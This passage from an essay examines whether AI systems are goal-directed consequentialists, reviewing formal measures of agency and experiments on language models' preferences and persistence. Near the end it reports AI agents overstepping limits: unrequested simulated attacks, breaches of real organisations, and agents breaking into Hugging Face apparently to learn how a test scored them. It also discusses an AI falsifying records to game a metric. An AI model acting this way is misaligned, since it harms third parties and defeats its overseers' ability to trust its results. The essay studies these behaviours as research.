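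A more recent objection to Shah also draws on reinforcement learning. A commenter argued that training which grades results would remove any preference for histories full of circular trades, so the possibility of such preferences hardly matters in practice. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument but a separate one, because it gives a reason to think that outcomes matter to the agent, which coherence arguments cannot do. The reply seems right, and it makes the case for expecting goal-directed AI depend on what developers reward. Grading only the finished task favours agents that care about results, but developers who also penalise every lie they catch along the way are grading part of the history too.

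### Health points and artificial livers

Ngo thinks Grace's essay overlooks a problem more basic than the strength of the pressure, which is that nobody knows what it means for a real agent, as opposed to one in a theorem, to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she suggests these are a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. That defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's construction applies again.

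He compares utility to the health points of characters in a computer game, who die when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, for example that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't show that they have health points, or that theorems about health points apply to them.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such theorems could still be a great advance. If someone proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat first involves giving each a number of health points, he argued, doctors could use the result even without a precise definition of damage. Ngo agreed that this would be valuable if it helped doctors set priorities. But he wouldn't want an engineer to design an artificial liver by giving it as many health points as possible, because health points mean nothing at the level of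 cells and tissues. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they use coherence theorems to reason about how to design AGI.

Ngo's argument still allows utility to be a rough summary of what an agent does, but it is harder to connect that summary to whatever produces the behaviour. Another commenter, Adam Shimi, hoped to do this by allowing only utility functions that make sense given how the agent thinks. Ngo replied that the pioneers of symbolic AI had also tried to formalise the concepts in a mind and had failed badly, though he admitted the analogy was loose. Such a restriction is easy to apply to the lamp, because its designer can list every state, but no one can yet list the states that a language model's utility function would range over.

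## What successful behaviour shows about how a system decides

Even if a utility function only summarises what a system does, a good summary may be enough to credit the system with goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. In this stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires. He distinguished it from the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics.

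*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The case for the intentional stance is much stronger for a program that plays the board game Go well. One part of AlphaGo, a neural network that turns each position directly into a move, plays at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

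So the network, like the program that learned Pong, can pass Dennett's test without being a consequentialist in the sense used here.

### Agents and devices on a grid

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" explanation is a table that gives the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, and there are more than 100 trillion such tables. An "agent" explanation is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. If the observer starts by thinking the two kinds of explanation equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

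P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the average probability that the agent explanations gave to the triangle's actual moves, and *D* is the same for the devices.

| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
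| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout trip wastes steps, but it is better evidence of a goal than the direct one because it ends at a balloon that is much harder to reach.

The answer also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, then turns back for a different one. An observer who assumes that every agent keeps a single goal would strongly favour the device explanation, while one who allows for agents that switch goals would favour the agent explanation by an even larger margin.

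Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, an observer could mistake it for something that aims to stop the water.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. They propose asking whether the rock would behave differently if the pipe were wider, and it would not.

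The main example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, stepping right succeeds only 30% of the time and stepping left 70%. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches to stepping left passes the test.

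To find out what the mouse wants, an experimenter can also make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by asking whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learning systems similarly. After training, the system's policy is fixed and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy if actions had different effects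 during training.

The same reasoning applies to a lookup table. A table that lists the best move for every possible chess position would never lose a game it could have won, even though it doesn't evaluate what a move will lead to. If a new rule made the checkmated player the winner, the table would still force checkmate and lose. Whoever compiled it would have filled it in differently under that rule, so the table and its compiler together pass the test.

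A bigger table could have a separate section for each set of rules. A system using it could look up the right section when told about the new rule and win, so it would pass the causal test for every change the table's compiler had anticipated. The test is therefore much better than a record of success at ruling out lucky rocks, but passing it doesn't show that a system works out consequences when it acts. A language model with fixed weights is a harder case, because it may press a different button if a user tells it that a button now does something else.

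The result also depends on what the experimenter includes in the model. If she leaves out the cheese and records only where the mouse goes, the method will label the mouse's position as its goal.

### Scoring a mouse

The causal test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

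To calculate the score, they need to know what an imperfect pursuer of the goal would do. They assume that it succeeds to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this means choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility), where *β* is zero for random behaviour and grows as the system gets better at pursuing the goal. The score is

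the highest value over *β* of the average of [ln P*β*(action taken) − ln(1/*k*)],

where *k* is the number of available actions.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting value of *β* also predicts 80%, so the average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score.

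| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the top score, because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as always running towards the cheese would be. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give such mice a negative score instead.

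A test of the measure used a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The best possible policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, but only 16.8 when the goal was extended to three squares. Many policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a system was trying to reach it. The same three-square policy scored 33.6 when the calculation searched for the goal that fitted it best. This score stayed high because the policy always made for the nearest goal squares, and few other policies would do well at reaching those particular squares.

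Searching for the best-fitting goal raises the same problem as Shah's twitching robot. If a goal can be any pattern in the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only effects on the surroundings. They say that scoring a language model on its goals for the text it writes would tell us little.

The score describes behaviour only in the situations measured. Two almost identical policies could get very different scores if one different first step took them to different parts of the grid. And because the score is calculated only from behaviour, a mouse that plans its route gets the same score as one that takes the same route by following a two-line table.

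### Betting on a sticky door

These tests check whether behaviour shows that a system has a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a system is good at many goals, its choices must contain an accurate model of how its surroundings work.

Their "general agent" is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy:

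probability of success ≥ (1 − *δ*) × the best achievable probability.

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 10%, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

The proof gives a method for extracting the model. Suppose a sticking door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. We want to find out this figure, but we can't watch the door. We tell the robot to push it ten times and let it choose between two goals: that the door opens more than *r* times, or that it opens at most *r* times. The robot's actions show which goal it has chosen. Since it pushes the door ten times either way, its choice amounts to a bet on how often the door will open.

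| *r* | Chance of more than *r* openings | Chance of at most *r* openings | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 15% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 65% | 35% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 62% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 15% | 85% | At most 8 |

We see only the last column. The robot switches between 6 and 7, which an optimal robot would do only if the door opened between 64% and 74% of the time. With a hundred pushes, we could narrow the range to about one percentage point. We could recover the probabilities of the immediate results of every action in every situation by asking similar questions about each one. Richens and colleagues call these probabilities a world model.

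An imperfect robot may sometimes choose the less likely goal when the two are close, which blurs the switching point. If *P* is the true probability of a result, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For a result with a probability of 70%, this gives the following limits.

| Depth of goals | Error if *δ* is 10% | Error if *δ* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 percentage points | 65 percentage points |
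| 101 | 7 | 20 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 6 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long tasks must have learned a good deal about its world. However, it may know little about rare events. At a depth of 101 and with *δ* at 10%, the error bound for a one-in-a-thousand event is nearly five times the event's probability.

Agents that care only about the next step need no such model. To open a door now, a robot has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

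The method also recovered models that were accurate on average from agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. These agents acted in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions, and every one failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### A model without a planner

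The theorem implies that capable agents have world models. It gives no reason to think that everything with a world model is an agent. A weather forecasting program models the atmosphere without acting to change it, and Bengio's Scientist AI would model far more. Richens and colleagues themselves describe passive "oracles", which some safety researchers favour, as essentially world models.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent consults its model when it acts. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table with an entry for every goal and history could satisfy the regret bound. We could query it about the door and get the right answer, even though it only looks up entries. Real systems can't store tables of that size, so some computation has to replace most of the entries. That makes planning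 more plausible in a very general agent, but the computation might instead be a large collection of learned shortcuts.

A general agent in the theorem's sense could also be unable to revise the model it has learned. If the hinges rusted and the door began to open only 20% of the time, a robot with a fixed policy might keep acting as if it opened 70% of the time. It would have met the theorem's conditions before the hinges rusted but would fail Kenton and colleagues' test afterwards.

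The theorem also has little to do with the kind of wanting that worries Christiano. By definition, its agent pursues whatever goal somebody gives it, so it would open the door or jam it depending on that goal.

Still, the result supports part of Yudkowsky and Byrnes's case. A system that can achieve many long and varied goals must have absorbed detailed information about what its actions lead to. But it may have absorbed that information during training and never compare outcomes afterwards, so the theorem doesn't settle whether agents are inevitably consequentialists.

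### Cheese, yellow things and lunch

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any measure can reveal a system's goals as objective facts. They point out that a mouse running through a maze towards cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, or might only have learned to look for something yellow. All of these descriptions predict the same run, and we can always make a goal more specific.

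The problem gets worse when other minds are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the other mouse has to model its rival, which may be modelling it in turn. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations quickly become intractable, and that the usual ways of simplifying them rely on assumptions that leave out much of what matters.

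Some of their examples are less troubling. In a maze with no cheese, wandering about does as well as any other strategy, so a mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse there a score of zero. This isn't a mistake, because they interpret a low score only as a lack of evidence for goals, not as evidence that the mouse has none.

A system's goals can also be hard to identify from its internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for such a program to recognise it. The result is a reason for caution about inferring goals from raw weights, but they acknowledge that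 the failure may also reflect the kind of program they used. It doesn't rule out finding goals by studying how a larger network works as it runs.

On one view, a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. Dennett might have accepted much of this, since he defined goals by their usefulness to someone predicting the system's behaviour.

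The argument that agency is not a natural kind leads to a similar conclusion. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is, not just what is useful to us. Researchers have never settled on one definition of an agent, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the complaint back to at least 1995. People who deny that agency is a natural kind compare it to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that once we know how someone's memories, character and body carry on over time, there is no deeper fact about whether she is the same person. Similarly, they argue, agency is only a summary of other facts about a system.

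This matters to the consequentialism claim because people who think of agency as one natural property may also think they know its perfect form, and so see a muddled system, such as a person, as an unfinished utility maximiser. But the argument is stronger against that ideal than against talk of goals in general. Critics have replied that agency may be as legitimate a category as many in biology, and that an animal with senses and limbs is hard to describe without it.

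### When a prediction is good enough

Judging whether a system is dangerous may not require settling any of this. Anyone who bets against the chess table will lose money, whether or not the table wants to win. Soares's behavioural sense of wanting relies on the same point. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the tools only where those assumptions are reasonable.

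Kenton and colleagues give an example of how this can be useful. A website that recommends articles might push its users towards extreme opinions because extreme users are easier to predict. To prevent this, engineers had proposed rewarding the software for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. But a model built from past clicks will include how people's opinions changed in response to earlier recommendations. If people had responded differently, the software would have learned to recommend different articles. It may therefore still be steering opinions, and the engineers can discover this without deciding whether software has desires.

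MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that could help evaluators find long-term aims in short tests. If a system can affect next week only through what it brings about by tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. To use this result, evaluators still have to measure the right things about tomorrow.

The choice between two descriptions of a system's goal matters in practice when they predict different behaviour. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to schedule operations, and waiting times fall for a year. The AI's goal might be to shorten waiting times or to shorten recorded waiting times, and the year's results fit both equally well. But if the AI gains the ability to edit the records, only the second description predicts that it will falsify them. The hospital could test this by giving the AI fake records that it can edit. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly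 favour watching systems in realistic simulations, though they admit that people may later use AI in ways that no simulation covered.

How a system decides matters most in unanticipated situations. A scheduling system that only looks up stored responses can falsify the records only if one of those responses does so. A system that works out the consequences of its actions each time could find a way to falsify them that nobody had thought to test.

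## What experiments on AI systems show about their goals

Kenton and colleagues propose changing what an action leads to, which can help show whether a system works out consequences or follows a habit, such as imitating what people write. Few experiments on language models do this. Most test whether a model finishes what it starts or whether its choices are consistent with one another, and a habit could produce either result.

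### Willingness and ability

A model that does a job badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*max − *R*₀),

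where *R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*max is the result the model would get by making full use of its own abilities. A weak model can therefore score a perfect 1 by doing its limited best.

The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. Averaging 16 readings of an 8-centimetre block would cut the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2.

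To estimate *R*max, the researchers had each model measure a single block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. Suppose towers built by random choices average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 16.8, and the model's actual towers average 16.2. The model's score is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

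In another task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a harder version, it had to build those towers while a fifth of its moves went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The hardest version also hid the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that required measuring, the researchers could not be sure that either fell short. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, and this gap lowered its score.

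The models often took too few measurements, and every model took fewer when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, the maximum height of a block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

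The models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task and mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a collapsed tower. The score therefore seems to measure a fairly stable trait, but that trait may not be how motivated a model is to do the task. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this could conflict with careful measuring. A model with a habit of brevity would get the same low score as one that considered taking more readings and concluded they weren't worth the effort. The tests also excluded reasoning models, because these kept inventing the environment's replies, so the results are a poor guide to later systems.

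### A map inside the model

A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not be trying to reach the exit, or it may be trying but have an inaccurate internal map of the maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal activity researchers can record. They gave the model a text picture of a whole grid, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and had it move to a goal square. About 97% of its moves were on a shortest path in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

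The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe labelled about 70 to 75% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but its map of the walls was imprecise.

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these matches could be due to chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often look right on a slightly shifted map. In full mazes, where chance matches are less likely, the share was 37%.

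Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time just before the model acted. Before the model had started reasoning, the probe correctly predicted the next five moves 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to hold at least a rough plan. But when the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They say it is still an open question whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

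Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's behaviour changed when an action's consequences did. In some grids a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. An agent choosing the shortest route has no reason to do this. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour mostly followed the change in consequences, but an old habit still affected some of its moves. These two influences are hard to tell apart in a test where they favour the same moves.

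### Choices that fit a single scale

The best-known evidence that language models have something like a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

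Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*. The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and the two squared spreads add up to 1, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time. The better these curves predict choices that the researchers held back from the fitting, the more the model behaves as if it had one scale of value.

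As models became more capable, the fit improved and preference cycles became rarer. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. The largest models did so in less than 1% of groups. Larger models also valued gambles at closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models over 60% of the time named the option they had ranked highest.

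Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems and aren't merely parroting opinions. The low rate of cycles in the models' preferences is good evidence that those preferences are consistent. The evidence that they are complete is weaker. The researchers measure completeness by how decisive and consistent a model is across different wordings, but the prompt gives the model no way to express a gap in its preferences. Detecting such a gap would take a test like Thornley's with the egg and the wedding album.

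A model's consistent answers could also come from imitation. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models are trained on much the same text. A predictor that had learned how people usually rank health and money could give consistent answers without wanting either. The team could also read a model's utilities from its internal activity, but that activity could just as easily represent what people value as what the model values.

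Others have questioned how much such answers mean. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models become less consistent when someone reverses the order of the options or negates a statement. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that stated preferences often differ from behaviour in both models and people. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so order does not affect their ranking, though it still affects the models' individual answers.

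Asking an AI for numerical values tests its consistency more strictly than asking it for rankings. If an AI judges that a customer would pay $40 for one lamp and $30 for another, it should also judge that she would pay $10 to exchange the cheaper lamp for the more expensive one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise models' answers to such questions. But those answers concern a person's preferences, so the inconsistency may only mean that models are bad at judging what other people want. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines models' own choices and reports that they respond to the economic content of a set of options and ignore irrelevant features. It also reports that further training could set one model's taste for risk at chosen levels,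 so a model would not necessarily defend a preference just because it is stable.

### Making models do what they chose

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from ten companies chose tasks and then had to do them. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Their favourite questions were designed to draw out the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they like. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles.

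These choices had some consequences for the model, since it then had to do the work. But they are better evidence of what models prefer to do than of what they want to bring about, because nothing outside the conversation depended on them. The preference for "leisure" may not be separate from a model's tendency to write about certain subjects, since choosing a question on one of those subjects leads to text the model was already likely to produce. Several models also strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but it still shows that some choices were not based on results.

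A more direct test is to offer a model something it ranks highly and see whether it works harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured how seven models ranked saving the lives of various groups and adopting various policies. The rankings were very coherent, predicting 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes near the top and others near the bottom. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

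| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51% |
| An added appeal to do well | 77% |
| "You are world-class" instead of "you are skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 41% |

The first figure comes from 8,400 pairs and is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because they did clearly better work when urged to do well. The sponsor also had some effect, since the models did worse work for a harmful cause, though this could be a trained habit of holding back around harmful subjects.

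This experiment changes the consequences and keeps the task the same, so it is a better test than any ranking of whether models choose by results. The models responded to instructions about how to behave and what role to play, but not to offers of more of what they had said they preferred. We would expect this from habit or imitation. But a consequentialist that didn't believe in the sponsor would also have ignored the offer, and a single piece of writing gives little scope for pursuing any goal. The result is strong evidence against treating a coherent ranking as a set of motives, and weaker evidence that these models have no motives.

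### Wrong goals and scattered mistakes

If an AI has a goal its developers did not intend, its failures should tend to point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models fail like agents pursuing the wrong goal or like a "hot mess" pursuing nothing in particular. They gave a model the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and divided its average error into two parts:

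error = bias² + variance.

A model's bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and its variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long and four models estimate its length. Each gives either a single answer or two answers equally often.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
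|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 104 or 116 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |
| 90 or 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 98 or 102 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The last model is by far the best but still has the highest possible incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of mistakes a model makes, not how many.

Hägele and colleagues applied similar calculations to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Hard problems take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. Even then, the long attempts were more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often.

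Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. They also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

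The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for the tasks they tested, but scattered mistakes don't show that a system lacks a goal. A chess player who loses in a different way each week may still want to win every time. All the tests except some open-ended safety questions had a known right answer, and the researchers believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They say that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. For example, if a company trains a model to make sales but doesn't reward honesty, improved versions might make fewer random mistakes but lie more often.

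Variance is also easier to remove than a wrong goal. Averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. An agent usually can't take back an email and try again, but it can check its work first. If developers train agents to do this, accidents may become less common while any bias remains.

### Four constitutions

Developers can also try to give a model a particular way of judging actions and see how far it spreads. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They wrote four "constitutions", each with ten articles:

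- The consequentialist constitution judges conduct by its results.
- The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever their benefits.
- The virtuous one asks the model to exercise good judgement and value its own integrity.
- The subordinate one tells it to leave ultimate goals to humans.

A larger model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests in line with each constitution, and Mistral learned to imitate the rewritten answers. Each version learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. For some versions, the other half covered many kinds of harm. For others, it covered only harassment or only illegal acts, and the researchers removed examples of one other kind of harm so that they could test the model on a kind it had not seen in training.

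The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered harmfully. Before any of this training, that share was 92% overall and 98% for chemical and biological requests.

| Constitution | Trained on many harms | Trained on harassment only | Trained on harassment only, chemical and biological requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8% | 19% | 32% |
| Deontological | 6% | 23% | 37% |
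| Virtuous | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| Subordinate | 16% | 36% | 44% |

Learning to refuse harassment therefore carried over to weapons, though only partly. The ranking of the versions also depended on the training. The virtuous version was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist version did best after training only on harassment. After training only on illegal acts, the consequentialist version did worse on misinformation than the virtuous and deontological versions. The constitutions alone were not enough to predict these results.

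All three moral theories condemn harassment, so a model's refusal of harmful requests doesn't reveal much about how it judges them. The researchers also asked which of 360 statements about ethics each version would endorse. The version trained on consequentialist answers about harassment agreed that it should maximise the happiness of as many people as possible, while the deontological and virtuous versions disagreed. So a few hundred examples on one subject taught the model a broader moral outlook, or brought out one it already had. The virtuous version is weaker evidence of this, because the original model already tended to endorse virtue ethics. The subordinate outlook carried over less clearly.

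None of this makes the consequentialist version a consequentialist in the sense used here. It learned by imitating answers that appealed to consequences, so it may have picked up the vocabulary without comparing outcomes. Its constitution describes consequentialism as mainly a standard for judging actions, which need not be the method for choosing them. The experiment measured refusals and opinions, not actions.

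A better test would put each version in Nadia's position, where one lie to her colleagues would prevent five lies to customers. The two versions should behave differently, because the deontological constitution forbids doing wrong to prevent others from doing wrong. The experimenter could then vary the number of lies prevented, or make the warning useless, and see which version's behavior changes.

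### Longer tasks and unrequested actions

Soares predicted that AI systems would show more wanting, in his behavioural sense, as they became able to finish longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the task length at which a model succeeds half the time was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the two most goal-directed models in the block tests, so those tests cover systems from near the start of this rise.

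AI systems have almost certainly also become more persistent at assigned work, because a system that gives up at the first setback won't finish a job that takes a person two days. But Soares calls this part of his claim almost tautological. It would be more informative to know whether this persistence extends beyond what the user asked for.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Astra with some safeguards switched off carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%. This fits Soares's prediction. But these rates count only completed attacks, and Astra is the more capable model, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have been just as inclined to attack but less able to finish. Everitt and colleagues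 designed their score to remove this ambiguity.

Real incidents are even harder to interpret as a trend. Companies ran more agents in 2026 than the year before and gave them more to do, so the number of incidents could have grown even if no agent had become more wilful. Some incidents may also reflect mistaken beliefs. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may be doing what it was told. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

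In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security test. METR found in its August report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers. Breaking into a company to learn about a scoring system looks like a means to an end, and Byrnes would expect it from systems trained to get high scores.

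Yet about 500 agents in the same test did not take part. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so some may have joined the attack because others proposed it. Agents may also have learned over many graded tasks to investigate anything connected with scores, and that habit could have set off the attack without any agent working out what it would gain.

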